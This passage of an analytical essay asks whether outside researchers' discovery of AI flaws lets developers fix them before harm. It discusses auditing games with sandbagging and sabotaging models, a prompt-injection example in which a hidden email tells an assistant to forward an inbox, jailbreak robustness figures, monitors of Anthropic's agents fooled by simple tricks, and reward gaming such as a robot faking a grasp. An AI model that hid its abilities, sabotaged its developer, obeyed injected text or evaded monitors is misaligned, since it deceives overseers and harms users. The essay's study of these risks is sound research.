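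Human auditors have since played two more games, with opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests. The team judged one model correctly in the first round, missing a model that was hiding its abilities and accusing all three harmless ones. After gaining more access, it judged two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

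One team's score isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the opposing team had deliberately given the models misleading quirks. But the false accusations still matter for the discovery premise, because developers have little reason to act on warnings from people who are usually wrong.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own researchers, working with an automated auditing agent, could identify models trained to sabotage the company. Given two hours, he judged all five models correctly, three saboteurs and two harmless ones. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

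Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would catch an overt saboteur. Sabotage is far more serious than flattery, but the auditor could find it because the models did it openly. A flaw's severity is therefore a poor guide to how soon people will notice it.

### Flaws that researchers find and do not report

If a researcher finds a flaw but doesn't report it, the developer gets no second chance. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors, argues that this happens often. In their summary of it, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report flaws, or tell only one of the companies affected. They don't say how many, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who work in the field.

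Their explanation is plausible. Researchers often don't know what to report, when, or to whom. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which good research can require. Stanford HAI reported that *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* calls for protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Reward programmes that cover AI systems often accept only security flaws, so someone who finds that a chatbot gives harmful advice may not qualify for a reward. In a talk on the paper, Longpre added that some people post a flaw on social media so that nobody else publishes it first. He contrasted this with ordinary software, where Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in the previous year for reporting flaws.

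In the capture-recapture example, suppose each team reports a random half of the flaws it found. Team A now lists 5, Team B lists 4, and on average they share 1. The estimated total is still (5 × 4) ÷ 1 = 20, but the developer has heard about 8 flaws instead of 14. If people prefer to report the most striking flaws, the lists will overlap more than they would with random reporting, and the estimate of how many flaws remain will also be too low.

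Longpre and Appel stress that a flaw in one system is often present in others. If a researcher finds a weakness in five companies' models but emails only one of them, the other four developers learn nothing from the discovery.

### How long flaws survive in ordinary software

Ordinary software has a longer record and offers a rough base rate. In 2017, the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, security holes that the software's maker does not know about. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported that they survived for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

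RAND measured the time from when somebody first found a flaw privately to its public disclosure, as Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* explains. The 6.9 years therefore leave out however long the flaw had existed before anyone found it, so RAND's figures do not measure the same thing as the discovery lags for AI models.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes a collection of exploits from 2002 to 2016 that included attacks on well-known products from Microsoft, Google and Adobe. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, and two groups rarely found the same one. In capture-recapture terms, a small overlap between skilled searchers suggests that there are many flaws nobody has found.

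The flaws RAND studied all came from one anonymous group, some of whose researchers had worked for governments. A group that collects flaws to use them may prefer those that others are unlikely to notice. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the data small and potentially idiosyncratic. It also pointed out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often rivals found them in secret.

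The comparison with AI is also loose because companies replace their models every year or so, and a flaw may disappear with its model before anyone finds it. A flaw that comes from the way companies build models, such as the memorising of training data, can pass to the next one. Still, RAND's figures are evidence against the idea that a flaw in a popular product must soon be found because millions of people use it. The first person to find a flaw may also not want it repaired.

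### Whether more searching would help

Optimists can accept all this and still argue that outsiders have barely started looking. Longpre and Appel write of thousands of independent researchers who could help to find flaws, and more teams would improve the odds. If one team has a 5 per cent chance of finding an obscure flaw, ten independent teams have a 40 per cent chance between them, and 45 teams have a 90 per cent chance. But if each team has only a 0.1 per cent chance, reaching 90 per cent would take about 2,300 teams. These figures also assume that each team's chance is independent of the others', so teams that all used the same methods would do much worse.

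Variety among the searchers therefore matters more than their number, which gives outsiders an advantage. Longpre estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, not all of which a company's testers speak. He also said that doctors and lawyers notice problems that engineers overlook. AuditBench offers some support for the value of variety. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator reports from Petri, a separate automated auditing program, its overall success fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. But it caught the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its success with the concern for animals fell from 60 to 37. The two approaches together would have covered more than either alone.

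AI-assisted search is the optimists' most promising reply, since a program can hold more conversations in a night than a research group can in a year. One of Anthropic's agents, built to probe a model widely, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many conversations it flagged, much as in the saboteur game. Large searches can also cost more than a university can pay. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that when METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, they had 1.2 million message-board entries to examine as well as the transcripts, and the AI analysis cost about $400,000. The agents doing that analysis were often unreliable.

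The remaining reply is that outsiders would find more flaws if companies gave them more access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The system was failing to check some of the agents' activity, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when the researcher warned them of the attack. No customer could have discovered this, so the result supports wider access. But if one person found several serious weaknesses in three weeks, the system most likely had many.

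Access also helps only if someone looks in the right place. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its agents' traffic, but Charnock and colleagues note that the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

It is also unclear how much outsiders gain from seeing inside a model. Tools for examining internals were key to finding the hidden aim in the game that Anthropic's agents replayed. In AuditBench, they helped on some models, made the investigator slightly worse on the more resistant ones, and never matched the best tools that only send text to the model and read its replies. On that evidence, academics with only a customer account are at less of a disadvantage than one might expect, though their chances of finding a well-hidden flaw are poor with or without access to the model's internals.

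## Whether finding a flaw leads to a lasting fix

An outsider's report lets a developer correct a mistake, and the optimists assume that developers will. They often do, as the four discoveries showed, but a patch leaves the cause of the flaw in place, so it accomplishes much less than a root-cause fix.

### Prompt injection, patched and unfixed

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read while working for somebody else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant may do it, because the model receives the user's request and the emails as a single stream of text and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow.

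If a model obeys commands hidden in emails, a developer can patch the weakness by training the model to ignore sentences like the one an attacker used, or by adding a filter that catches them. The attacker then rewords the sentence, and the developer needs another patch. A root-cause fix would stop any text in an email from acting as a command, however it is worded.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers can remove it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally dependable method for language models. A general reason, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, is that weaknesses in these models are often harder to identify precisely than those in ordinary software, because the models are shaped by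 data instead of a programmer's logic.

The security company Preamble says in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that it reported prompt injection in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. The weakness was still there months later, when other researchers found it and news of it spread on Twitter. In July 2026, Panfilov's team could still make a model obey an instruction hidden in a shared log.

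Developers and government agencies no longer promise to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be, and advised organisations to focus on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a similar warning that current safeguards "aren't foolproof" against injected instructions.

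A third kind of response limits the impact of a flaw. An email assistant that must ask the user before it sends anything can still follow a hidden instruction, but the user has a chance to stop the email. OpenAI's fix for emergent misalignment, training on a few hundred harmless examples, similarly corrects a model after the problem appears, and the next model can still develop it.

### Repairs that followed an audit

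The clearest evidence for the optimists predates ChatGPT. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

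Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, to compare companies that had faced public criticism with companies that had not.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
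| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their biggest improvements were for the group they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the paper had not named, still had higher error rates than any of those three, although the problem had been public since 2018. A published flaw apparently put much more pressure on the companies named in the paper than on their competitors.

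The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2018, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies may have begun work on their new versions before the audit. Raji and Buolamwini also used the same portraits as the first audit, so a company could have prepared for them.

Face analysis was also unusually well suited to repair. The auditors could express the flaw as a single error rate, and a company could lower that rate by training on more varied faces, which addresses a likely cause. There is no such obvious fix for a chatbot's tendency to follow hidden instructions.

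### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The best recent measurements concern jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still the latest edition in October 2026, compares how long experts took to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. The first model took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required them to develop a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

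The Institute attributes this progress to several layers of protection, including better refusal training and monitors that check conversations as they happen, and to companies' greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and repair them quickly. Here, finding flaws does lead to repairs, though companies and their contractors do much of the searching themselves.

Both attacks worked about equally well once the experts had developed them, so the improvement was that breaking in took more effort. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. The Institute found that progress elsewhere was much more limited, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably safer. In one public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation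 in how well models resisted attack. The Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

The Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that finding one in GPT-5.5 took them six hours in 2026. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. That test was part of an evaluation of hacking ability, so the six hours are not directly comparable with the seven hours for biology.

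A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no better at resisting the experts' attacks. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent that cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI mitigated the jailbreaks reported to it, but the Institute expected that people would find similar ones.

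Outside testers with smaller budgets got a more encouraging result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, and the most expensive model to break cost over a hundred times as much as the cheapest. This is compatible with the Institute's finding, since a skilled and persistent attacker can get past a defence that stops a cheaper attack. A second chance against casual misuse is worth having, but the people most likely to cause a disaster may also be the most willing to spend $14,000.

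OpenAI's own figures also show progress but not a complete fix. In its tests with jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better by learning from their failures, or worse because OpenAI monitors accounts and can block them.

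OpenAI repeatedly patches and retests its models. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI says it reproduces the attack, mitigates it and tests the model again. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI used regression testing, which checks that a new version has not brought back an old fault. This should make patches last from one model to the next, but it covers only known attacks.

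Many patches could come close to fixing the root cause if each one stopped a whole family of attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. The Institute's results suggest that enough families remain for its experts to keep finding new ones.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data comes closer to fixing the cause, because the model then has less harmful knowledge to reveal. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models while sparing their other abilities. However, someone who downloaded such a model might be able to undo the effect with further training. Other safeguards on open-weight models are weaker still, since anyone with a copy can remove the model's trained refusals and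 switch off any monitors with little effort.

### Reports that wait for an answer

A developer can fix a flaw only if it learns of the flaw and chooses to act. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. But they also say the reporting system discourages people from telling companies about jailbreaks.

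OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for some jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Google tells people to use the reporting buttons inside its products, which don't let anyone properly describe a method of attack. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

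Gleave's organisation tests models before release for many developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies have an incentive to stay silent, because a record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. The two do not show that this explains any particular unanswered email.

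Public pressure seems to change companies' behaviour, as it did after the face-analysis audit. The US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for such jailbreaks that anyone can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Its programme for weapons jailbreaks still requires a non-disclosure agreement, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave see no sign that the risk from those jailbreaks is smaller.

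Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Ten of the 14 policies that addressed prompt injection accepted reports about it, compared with 3 of the 11 that addressed jailbreaks.

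Several companies defended their exclusions by saying that the flaws have no root-cause fix. OpenAI said that problems with a model's security are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible. Piao and colleagues infer that companies are selling products they admit they cannot fix, or at least not directly. A company could answer that it still wants to hear about these flaws through another channel. OpenAI offers one, but without a reward.

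Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with academic papers to see how far companies lag behind research. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to state that they would accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT appeared.

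These dates show when companies changed their written policies, but a company may have fixed flaws long before that. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code, although their policy never mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues therefore warn against treating every delay as an oversight. Their figures are better evidence of whether outsiders know where to report a flaw than of how long a fix takes.

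Even flaws that an ordinary software update can fix can go unfixed for some time. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants connect to other programs. Two years later the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on it, mostly in how developers had used the standard. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but that many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed.

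Publicity may not have produced the five repairs, because security firms often wait for a fix before they publish. Some of the private reports may also have been recent. But the case illustrates a growing imbalance between finding flaws and fixing them. After some initial research led by people, the firm used an AI tool to speed up the search, which one of its researchers said took three days. Noa Hen, the firm's co-founder, said that businesses were receiving so many warnings that "they can't fix it all".

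According to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed that month's widespread outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems. In the same article, Senator Mark Warner said AI was exposing weaknesses so quickly that the rush to patch them strained those systems. The organisations gave other causes, such as a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, so the outages are only a possible sign that fixes are falling behind the discovery of flaws.

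More reports of flaws do not help a developer who lacks the staff to read them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute favour public reporting programmes, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work.

### The argument that repairs could make things worse

The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, gives a reason to think that people could end up worse off even if developers repaired every flaw that outsiders reported. It argues that if AI threatens humanity's existence, as pessimists assume, safety measures may do harm.

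They make their argument about AI by analogy with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher would kill her, so a well-wisher should refuse to give her the chalk.

1. (Certain Failure) A safety failure will occur.
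2. (Getting Worse) The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. (Comparison) We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. (Common Decency) We should not do something if we expect that doing it will make things worse.

So we should not provide AI safety measures.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must decide which premise to give up. They do not extend it to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments do not later become more dangerous.

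Much depends on what counts as a failure. They suggest defining it as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. No flaw described so far comes close, so in their climbing analogy a patch for a jailbreak is a piece of chalk. The short fall they would accept is a disaster that kills 10,000 people, rather than a later one that kills far more. They say other definitions would also work, but not one with a very low threshold. If GPT-4o's flattery counted, for example, the first failure would already have happened, and nobody could change how powerful AI was at the time.

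The Comparison premise is plausible for some repairs. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that an unrepaired flaw can take a model out of use, so a company that repairs flaws well can expect to keep selling its models and building stronger ones. But many repairs have little effect on the pace of development. OpenAI would probably have built GPT-5, released in 2025, whether or not it had patched ChatGPT's leak of training data in 2023.

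An example with invented numbers shows how effective repairs would have to be if the Comparison premise were true. Suppose the first failure would come after two years if nothing were repaired, that repairs would either prevent it or delay it by two years, and that the harm a failure would do doubles every year. A delayed failure would then do four times as much harm, so repairs would reduce the expected harm only if they had more than a 75 per cent chance of preventing the failure. At exactly 75 per cent, the remaining 25 per cent chance of four times the harm equals the original harm.

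Optimists can reply by rejecting Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that it isn't enough to make disasters rarer, because that only postpones the first one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles:

- Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can be (bottlenecking).
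- Near-perfect safety takes very precise control, while damage takes none (the perfection barrier).
- If AI helps with both defence and attack, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough (equilibrium fluctuation).

The backlog of unfixed software flaws is a small example of bottlenecking, and the Institute's unbroken success at jailbreaking fits the perfection barrier. Neither makes failure certain. With a constant 1 per cent chance of failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising after that. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would not exceed 2 per cent. The dispute is about whether the yearly risk stays above some minimum. With patches alone, it probably does, because new variants keep appearing. Root-cause fixes might lower that minimum. The philosophers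 acknowledge that the obstacles they describe may rest on empirical assumptions that need further study.

The reply closest to the optimists' view is that people learn from failures, so what matters is the whole series of climbs. Cappelen and colleagues call this a form of holism. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, the same reasoning makes it a bad idea on every climb. They add that institutions may be too slow to apply a lesson before AI has advanced further.

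Repeating the argument for withholding safety measures after each disaster assumes that one disaster has no effect on later development, which anyone who believes people learn from disasters would deny. The argument also depends on some learning. If nobody changed course after the smaller disaster, development would continue and people would suffer both that disaster and the larger one later, so withholding safety measures would have gained nothing.

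The philosophers come close to granting this when they discuss another reply. They describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but everyone should still save it. They respond that the AI case is less clear-cut, partly because losing the village might lead people to protect the town. In that case, people would learn from the failure and take safety measures, which they should withhold according to the original argument.

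Another reply is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, and observe that every possible benefit has a competing possible harm.

The time gained by repairing a flaw can also be useful. The Institute's trends report describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which strong safeguards on the leading models delay cheap and widespread misuse while governments and other defenders prepare. If those preparations reduced the damage from a later failure enough, Getting Worse would be false. Cappelen and colleagues would expect the same three obstacles to limit preparation. They may be right, but their argument then depends on a forecast of how well people will use the time.

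They concede the most on mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the damage once a failure happens. They are mostly sceptical of it, because it also relies on fallible people and may delay the failure until AI is stronger. But they allow that handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea. Handles take the climber higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so a fall from a greater height may do less damage. By that standard, a filter that catches known prompt injections is like chalk, whereas a rule that an assistant must ask before sending email is like a handle, because it still limits the harm when an injection gets through.

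## What low-stakes flaws can teach about high-stakes ones

If outsiders found every flaw in today's models and developers repaired them all, pessimists could still object that the flaws were low-stakes. They would be claiming both that no flaw found so far could have caused a catastrophe and that lessons from these flaws don't transfer to systems that could cause one. Optimists can accept the first claim, because they expect dangerous flaws to appear first in forms people survive. But if the second claim is true, people could study the mild form of a flaw and still be unprepared for the severe one.

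### The worst that the known flaws could have done

The table gives a realistic worst case for each of the main flaws discussed so far. These are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Flaw | Worst realistic result | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memorised training data | Criminals use people's private details for fraud or harassment | The passages that researchers confirmed were already in public data sets |
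| Leaked model parameters | A rival learns the size of a commercial model | Nobody can run a model from one layer |
| Emergent misalignment | A company's customised chatbot gives a user fatal advice | The fault appeared only after fine-tuning, in models that could do little except talk |
| Recoverable hidden reasoning | Thieves use leaked passwords to break into companies | Owners can change a password once they know it has leaked |
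| GPT-4o's flattery | Vulnerable users harm themselves or others | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Errors in face analysis | Automated systems wrongly turn women away from a service | Staff can overrule the system |
| Prompt injection | An attacker uses a company's AI agent to steal or destroy its data | The agent can reach only what its user has connected to it |
| Universal jailbreaks | Someone uses a model's help to make a biological weapon | The attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill |

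Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggested 10,000 deaths as the threshold for a serious safety failure. Only the jailbreaks in the last row could plausibly reach it, depending on how much a model's advice adds to what an attacker could do without it. Government testers and company contractors found many of those jailbreaks, so the pessimists' first claim is close to correct for academic discoveries but less well supported for released models in general.

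Humanity might get a second chance even after a biological attack. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people and still leave governments able to restrict the models that helped cause it. Governments would not have that option if a misaligned system had taken control.

The flaws in the table are also low-stakes for different reasons. Revealing a model's size would do little harm however capable the model was. Emergent misalignment was mild because the affected models were weak. A chatbot that tells users AI should enslave humans is harmless while it has no means of enslaving anyone, but the same fault would be much more serious in a system that ran a company's computers. A flaw that is mild only because the model is weak could be a useful preview of a high-stakes one, if what people learn from the weak model is still true of the strong one.

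### Yudkowsky's argument from irretrievable failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people must align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try. Some critics took him to mean that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing. Yudkowsky (2026) explained what he did mean in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. His three main examples are projects that failed even though the people in charge had experience, tested their work or had a way to make repairs.

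NASA's Viking 1 lander had operated on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix such problems. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

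Yudkowsky concludes that the lander was harder to fix than a machine on Earth, even though repairs could be sent to it, because a mistake could destroy the means of repair. Much the same is true of AI. Developers can withdraw or retrain a model only while they control the computers it runs on, and a capable misaligned system might take that control away.

In the second example, experience and testing were not enough to prevent failure. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact 330 days later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the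 relevant physics extremely well. But its tests on Earth had not reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity.

The third example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders had studied the First World War and wanted to prevent a sudden German breakthrough. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, giving them time to move troops there. Some war games had suggested that the Germans might attack through the forest. In May 1940 they did, faster than the French had planned for, and France fell before it could apply the lesson. Yudkowsky adds that the earlier war had partly misled the generals by making them confident in beliefs that were no longer true.

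The French plan failed at a place the planners had considered and discounted, and France had no opportunity to revise it. That is true even though, as some readers correctly objected, the forts did their job of pushing a German attack north into Belgium, where the main Allied armies were supposed to meet it.

Yudkowsky then argues that AI researchers who want to be sure of surviving an experiment that goes wrong must run it on a system that could not have defeated them. They must then apply what they learned to a system that could. The second system will be more capable and in a different position. A weak system that reasons correctly knows that it cannot win, so its good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when even a thief has good reason to repay the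 ten dollars.

He also expects the change from safe experiments to real superintelligence to be far larger than the change from a laboratory to a flight to Mars. NASA's engineers understood both the test chamber and the conditions in space, whereas AI researchers have a poor understanding of how even current models think.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review, Steven Adler illustrates their argument with the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in the Martian atmosphere until a craft enters it, and the lander seems to have crashed because its engineers did not anticipate those conditions perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to the hardest of these missions, but argue that it would be harder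 because rocket scientists can at least rely on precise engineering.

In their terms, people have to align an AI Before it is able to kill them, and the alignment has to hold After it is able to. Suppose a country wanted to test a man called Bob as a possible dictator by having him play dictator of a town. Bob would know the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good conduct would be weak evidence of how he would behave with an army.

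An obvious reply, much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that nobody would promote Bob from a small town to absolute power in one step. If he were untrustworthy, he would probably make some mistakes on the way up, and the mistakes would grow with his responsibilities. On this view, disaster would come only after people had wasted every one of many chances.

Pessimists can accept this and still expect a disaster. A developer under commercial pressure might notice each failure, reduce it enough to keep selling the product, and then build a stronger system that still has part of the problem. The developer would get several second chances and use none of them to remove the cause. The history of prompt injection resembles this, though its consequences so far have been much smaller.

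Yudkowsky's historical examples show that a well-prepared team can fail at something it cannot repeat, but not how often this happens, because he chose projects that failed. Viking 1 was also NASA's first Mars landing, and it worked for six years before the update that ended its mission. One commenter on the post pointed out that Germany also had only one real chance to break through the Ardennes, and it succeeded. Having only one attempt makes failure worse and removes the chance to learn from it, but the probability of failure depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared.

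Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that alignment is extremely hard. A Lawfare reviewer judged that he and Soares had not proven their book's central thesis, because it rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The record of academic discovery could matter for the third question, since it concerns what people learn in the meantime.

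### When trial and error stops working

Most engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this the iterative design loop. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity probably survives if this loop can solve alignment, so the cases to worry about are those where it fails. Two familiar causes of failure are a sudden jump in AI's abilities and a system that deceives the people testing it. He adds several that require neither.

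People may hide problems instead of solving them. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail without producing a message, so the dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers still have the same problems. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has the same effect because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

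ChatGPT's memorised data is a good real example of a hidden flaw, because training had concealed the text without removing it. But the case also shows that outsiders can recover such text.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works and people share it around the world, but nobody has asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Outside researchers are some help because their backgrounds are more varied, but their help may come too late. Leaded petrol solved a real problem with engines, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the harm it did to people. Countries eventually banned it, so they had a second chance, but only after exposing whole populations to lead.

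Some goals are hard to measure. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which works, but no quick result shows whether someone has given Bob good help in deciding whether he ought to vote for her. Wentworth takes this example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and regards the difficulty of measurement as the deepest problem, since working out what people want is itself part of alignment. In the successful audit of face-analysis systems, by contrast, everyone could use a single error rate to see whether a company had improved.

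A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he treats iterative design as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree. The commenter argued that humanity may survive if it works well enough, and that a technique such as RLHF could help reach that level even if it hid some problems. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the problems their customers notice anyway, so research aimed at those problems adds little. He gave a probability close to 1 that iterative design alone would fail to align human-level AI.

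His answer is a better criticism of some alignment research than of academic discovery. Ordinary customers would probably never have noticed any of the four flaws that outsiders found after release, so the outsiders added something the market would not have. His high probability rests largely on analogies, though, and the commenter was right that they don't justify near-certainty.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, by an advocate of corrigible AI (AI that accepts correction), considers whether developers could start with a fairly obedient system and carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible. Even this advocate thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. Someone can therefore believe that careful iteration might work and still think nobody should rely on it.

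### Reasons to expect lessons to carry over

Replying to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn about it beforehand. He points out that researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, set standards that nobody yet meets for understanding a model's internals, and work on unsolved theoretical questions. Planting a hidden aim in a model and asking teams to find it is work of this sort.

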